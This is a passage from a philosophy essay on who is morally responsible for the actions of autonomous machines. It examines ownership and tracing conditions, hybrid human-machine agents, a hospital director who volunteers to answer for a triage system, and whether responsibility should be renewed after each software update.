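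Their argument seems stronger on ownership, though perhaps not on responsibility generally. When the water company adopts a policy because its directors care about the river, the reasoning behind the policy looks like the directors' own. Courtenage explains why the company is not a puppet of its founders, but this does not show that it has a mechanism of its own rather than one that belongs to its directors.

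Still, we can sketch how a company might take responsibility in something like Fischer and Ravizza's sense. The water company could keep records of how its gates affect people on the river. It could treat some complaints as deserved, change its procedures in response, and base its view of itself on the records rather than on its advertising. This approach is appealing because all of these practices could continue after Marta moved to Lisbon.

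But a company can have all the right files and nobody who reads them. When Owen took over, the notes on the update might have been in a folder at head office, and they would not have helped the angler. For the company's view of itself to have any effect, we would have to require the people who run the gates to share it. So we still have to ask what particular people know and accept, although the company can do a lot to make sure that somebody always knows and accepts it.

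Another proposal is to count the machine as a member of the group. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, discuss the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser's suggestion that people and machines acting together can form hybrid agents. The hybrid would be a moral agent, and its machines would carry part of the responsibility. This fits rather well with the extended-mind proposal, because a weapon did not seem to extend any one person's mind, and a hybrid agent could be the owner that proposal lacked.

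Hakli and Mäkelä reject the proposal. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either, and that humans and machines cannot form a morally responsible collective. Sharing responsibility in this way also carries a practical risk. If an inquiry decided that a weapon bore a fifth of the blame for a bad strike, nobody could do anything useful with the weapon's share, and the commander and the manufacturer would both argue that it should be subtracted from their own.

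### Volunteering to answer for a machine

A person could instead agree to answer for whatever a machine does. Suppose a hospital is about to introduce a system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. It learns from past cases, and nobody can say exactly how it will rank people. Ingrid, the medical director, tells the staff and the public that she will answer for it. Months later, the system puts a man with an unusual kind of heart attack near the back of the queue, and he dies. No reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

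Because Ingrid promised to answer to the man's family, they have someone to question, and she owes them an explanation, an apology and perhaps help in getting compensation. It is much less clear that she is to *blame* for the death, because blame usually depends on what someone did, knew and ought to have found out, and her promise cannot change any of these. If I promise to pay for any window my son breaks, I owe the money when he breaks one, even though I didn't break it.

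Taking responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense is quite different from making a promise like Ingrid's, because it depends on well-founded beliefs about oneself, which people cannot acquire just by deciding to. Ingrid can make her promise in an afternoon, or even after the man has died. Even Phil the sceptic could make it, since he could sincerely promise to explain what went wrong and to pay for it.

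Volunteering may still lead to something closer to ownership. Because Ingrid expects to face the families, she has a reason to ask how the system handles unusual cases, to watch the nurses use it, and to insist on being able to switch it off. After a year of this, she knows what the system does, and her sense that she is answerable for it rests on experience. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hope that control will secure responsibility, whereas Ingrid accepts responsibility first and gains control because of it.

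In this way she perhaps comes to own her practice of relying on the system, rather than the system itself. She has learned when to trust its rankings and has had to defend that trust to others. This is a kind of practical reasoning, and even if the machine owns nothing, she can own that reasoning in the ordinary way.

Much depends on whether she has the time and authority to act on her promise. A junior nurse who signed the same statement because her manager told her to would face the families' anger without the authority to switch the system off. Tesla likewise told its drivers that they were responsible, and the interviews that Suryana and colleagues analysed suggest that this did not reliably make them careful.

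### Three repairs to tracing

What Ingrid did suggests ways to strengthen the tracing condition. One is to require somebody who accepts responsibility for the system, rather than somebody who is merely in a position to understand that others may blame them. This would restore the part of ownership that concerns how the agent sees herself. The programmers who knew about the tractors but left the choice of targets to the commanders would no longer meet the condition, so somebody would have to settle whose job it was before the army could use the weapon.

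A condition that requires people to accept responsibility would let them avoid it by refusing. If Phil supervises delivery robots but accepts no responsibility for them, the condition would excuse him, much as Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 condition would. We can avoid most of this problem by requiring acceptance *before* anyone uses a system, without making it a condition of blame afterwards. A firm could then not send out its robots until somebody had accepted responsibility for them. If it sent them out anyway, we could still blame anyone who was in a position to know better. The tracing condition would split into a strict one for releasing a system and a weaker one for blaming people.

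A second repair is to restore the evidence clause, which would require the responsible person to have good evidence for her beliefs about the system and about her own position. The clause would exclude the downstream team for as long as the team relied on the fabricator's briefing, and it would favour people who would notice a change in their system.

This repair needs a definition of "appropriate", which Fischer and Ravizza never gave. The definition could not require first-hand experience, because nobody has any with a new system, and a hospital that waited a year to gain it might lose patients the system would have saved. Tests and simulations would have to count. Reliable testimony would also have to count, because otherwise no pilot could meet the condition. An inspector would then have to examine the sources of a team's beliefs as well as the beliefs.

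It is also unclear what evidence people could have about blame when a machine is new. The girl with the blocks grew up among people who had long agreed, roughly, on which excuses to accept, but the first person to supervise delivery robots has no such agreement to learn from. She may have to argue about what she can fairly be held responsible for, and her early beliefs about it will probably be guesses.

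The third repair is to require people to renew both their acceptance and their evidence whenever the system changes. This addresses the gap that opened when the water company changed the gates after Marta left. The company would have had to keep the new forecasting feature switched off until someone in charge had studied it and agreed to answer for it. If the notes had been in a folder, this requirement would have given someone a reason to read them.

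Renewal could take a lot of time. If an operator needs two days to study each update and the updates arrive weekly, she will spend 40 per cent of a five-day week on them. She will soon start signing without reading. Some updates fix dangerous faults, and leaving those faults in place while she catches up would be foolish. The company could then install the fix at once and have somebody operate the gates by hand until she has studied it.

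The company could require renewal only for updates that matter, such as those that give the gates a new reason to open. But whoever decides which updates matter must already understand the system to decide well. Systems that learn while in use are even harder to handle, because they may not change on any particular day. The company could limit how far a system's behaviour may drift before somebody has to review it again, but this only works for changes the company has thought to measure.

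None of these requirements would expose the supplier who gradually made an operator care less about bystanders. She accepts responsibility for the weapon and has good evidence about it, and she could renew both after every software update because the weapon has not changed in any way she would fail to notice. We could extend the third repair to changes in people. After each refresher course, she could compare her recent decisions with those she made a year earlier. She might then notice that she would once have rejected the strike on the lorry, and could ask why she no longer does. This would not always work, because someone whose values have changed may think her old decisions were squeamish.

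### The case for leaving tracing alone

A defender of tracing could reject all of these repairs because they address the wrong agent. If we hold only humans responsible, a machine does not need to own its mechanism, any more than a drunk driver's car does. The commander who launches a weapon already owns her practical reasoning. She may lack knowledge of the weapon, which the tracing condition is meant to supply. Hakli and Mäkelä's arguments give this defence some support, since they imply that the machine is not a rival candidate for blame. Courtenage's arguments do too, except where the design is very weak.

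The defence is good as far as the machine is concerned. It makes ownership a condition on the *people* to whom we trace a system's actions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could add that those people must own their reasoning. We could take this for granted for most engineers and operators, as we do for accountants. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracing as a formulation of the ownership condition, which suggests that anyone who meets the tracing condition also meets the ownership condition. The car designer whom psychologists made indifferent to cyclists is a counterexample.

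The defence also challenges the idea that justified applying Fischer and Ravizza's theory to machines. If a weapon is part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, it is fair to ask who owns the whole mechanism, including the weapon. A defender who says the weapon needs no owner seems to be treating it as an instrument, and the deaths it causes as consequences of the commander's decision to use it. The commander can then be responsible for those deaths if she could have foreseen them, which is close to Matt King's account of drunk driving. The tracking condition would still apply after this change, since it never depended on who owns the mechanism.
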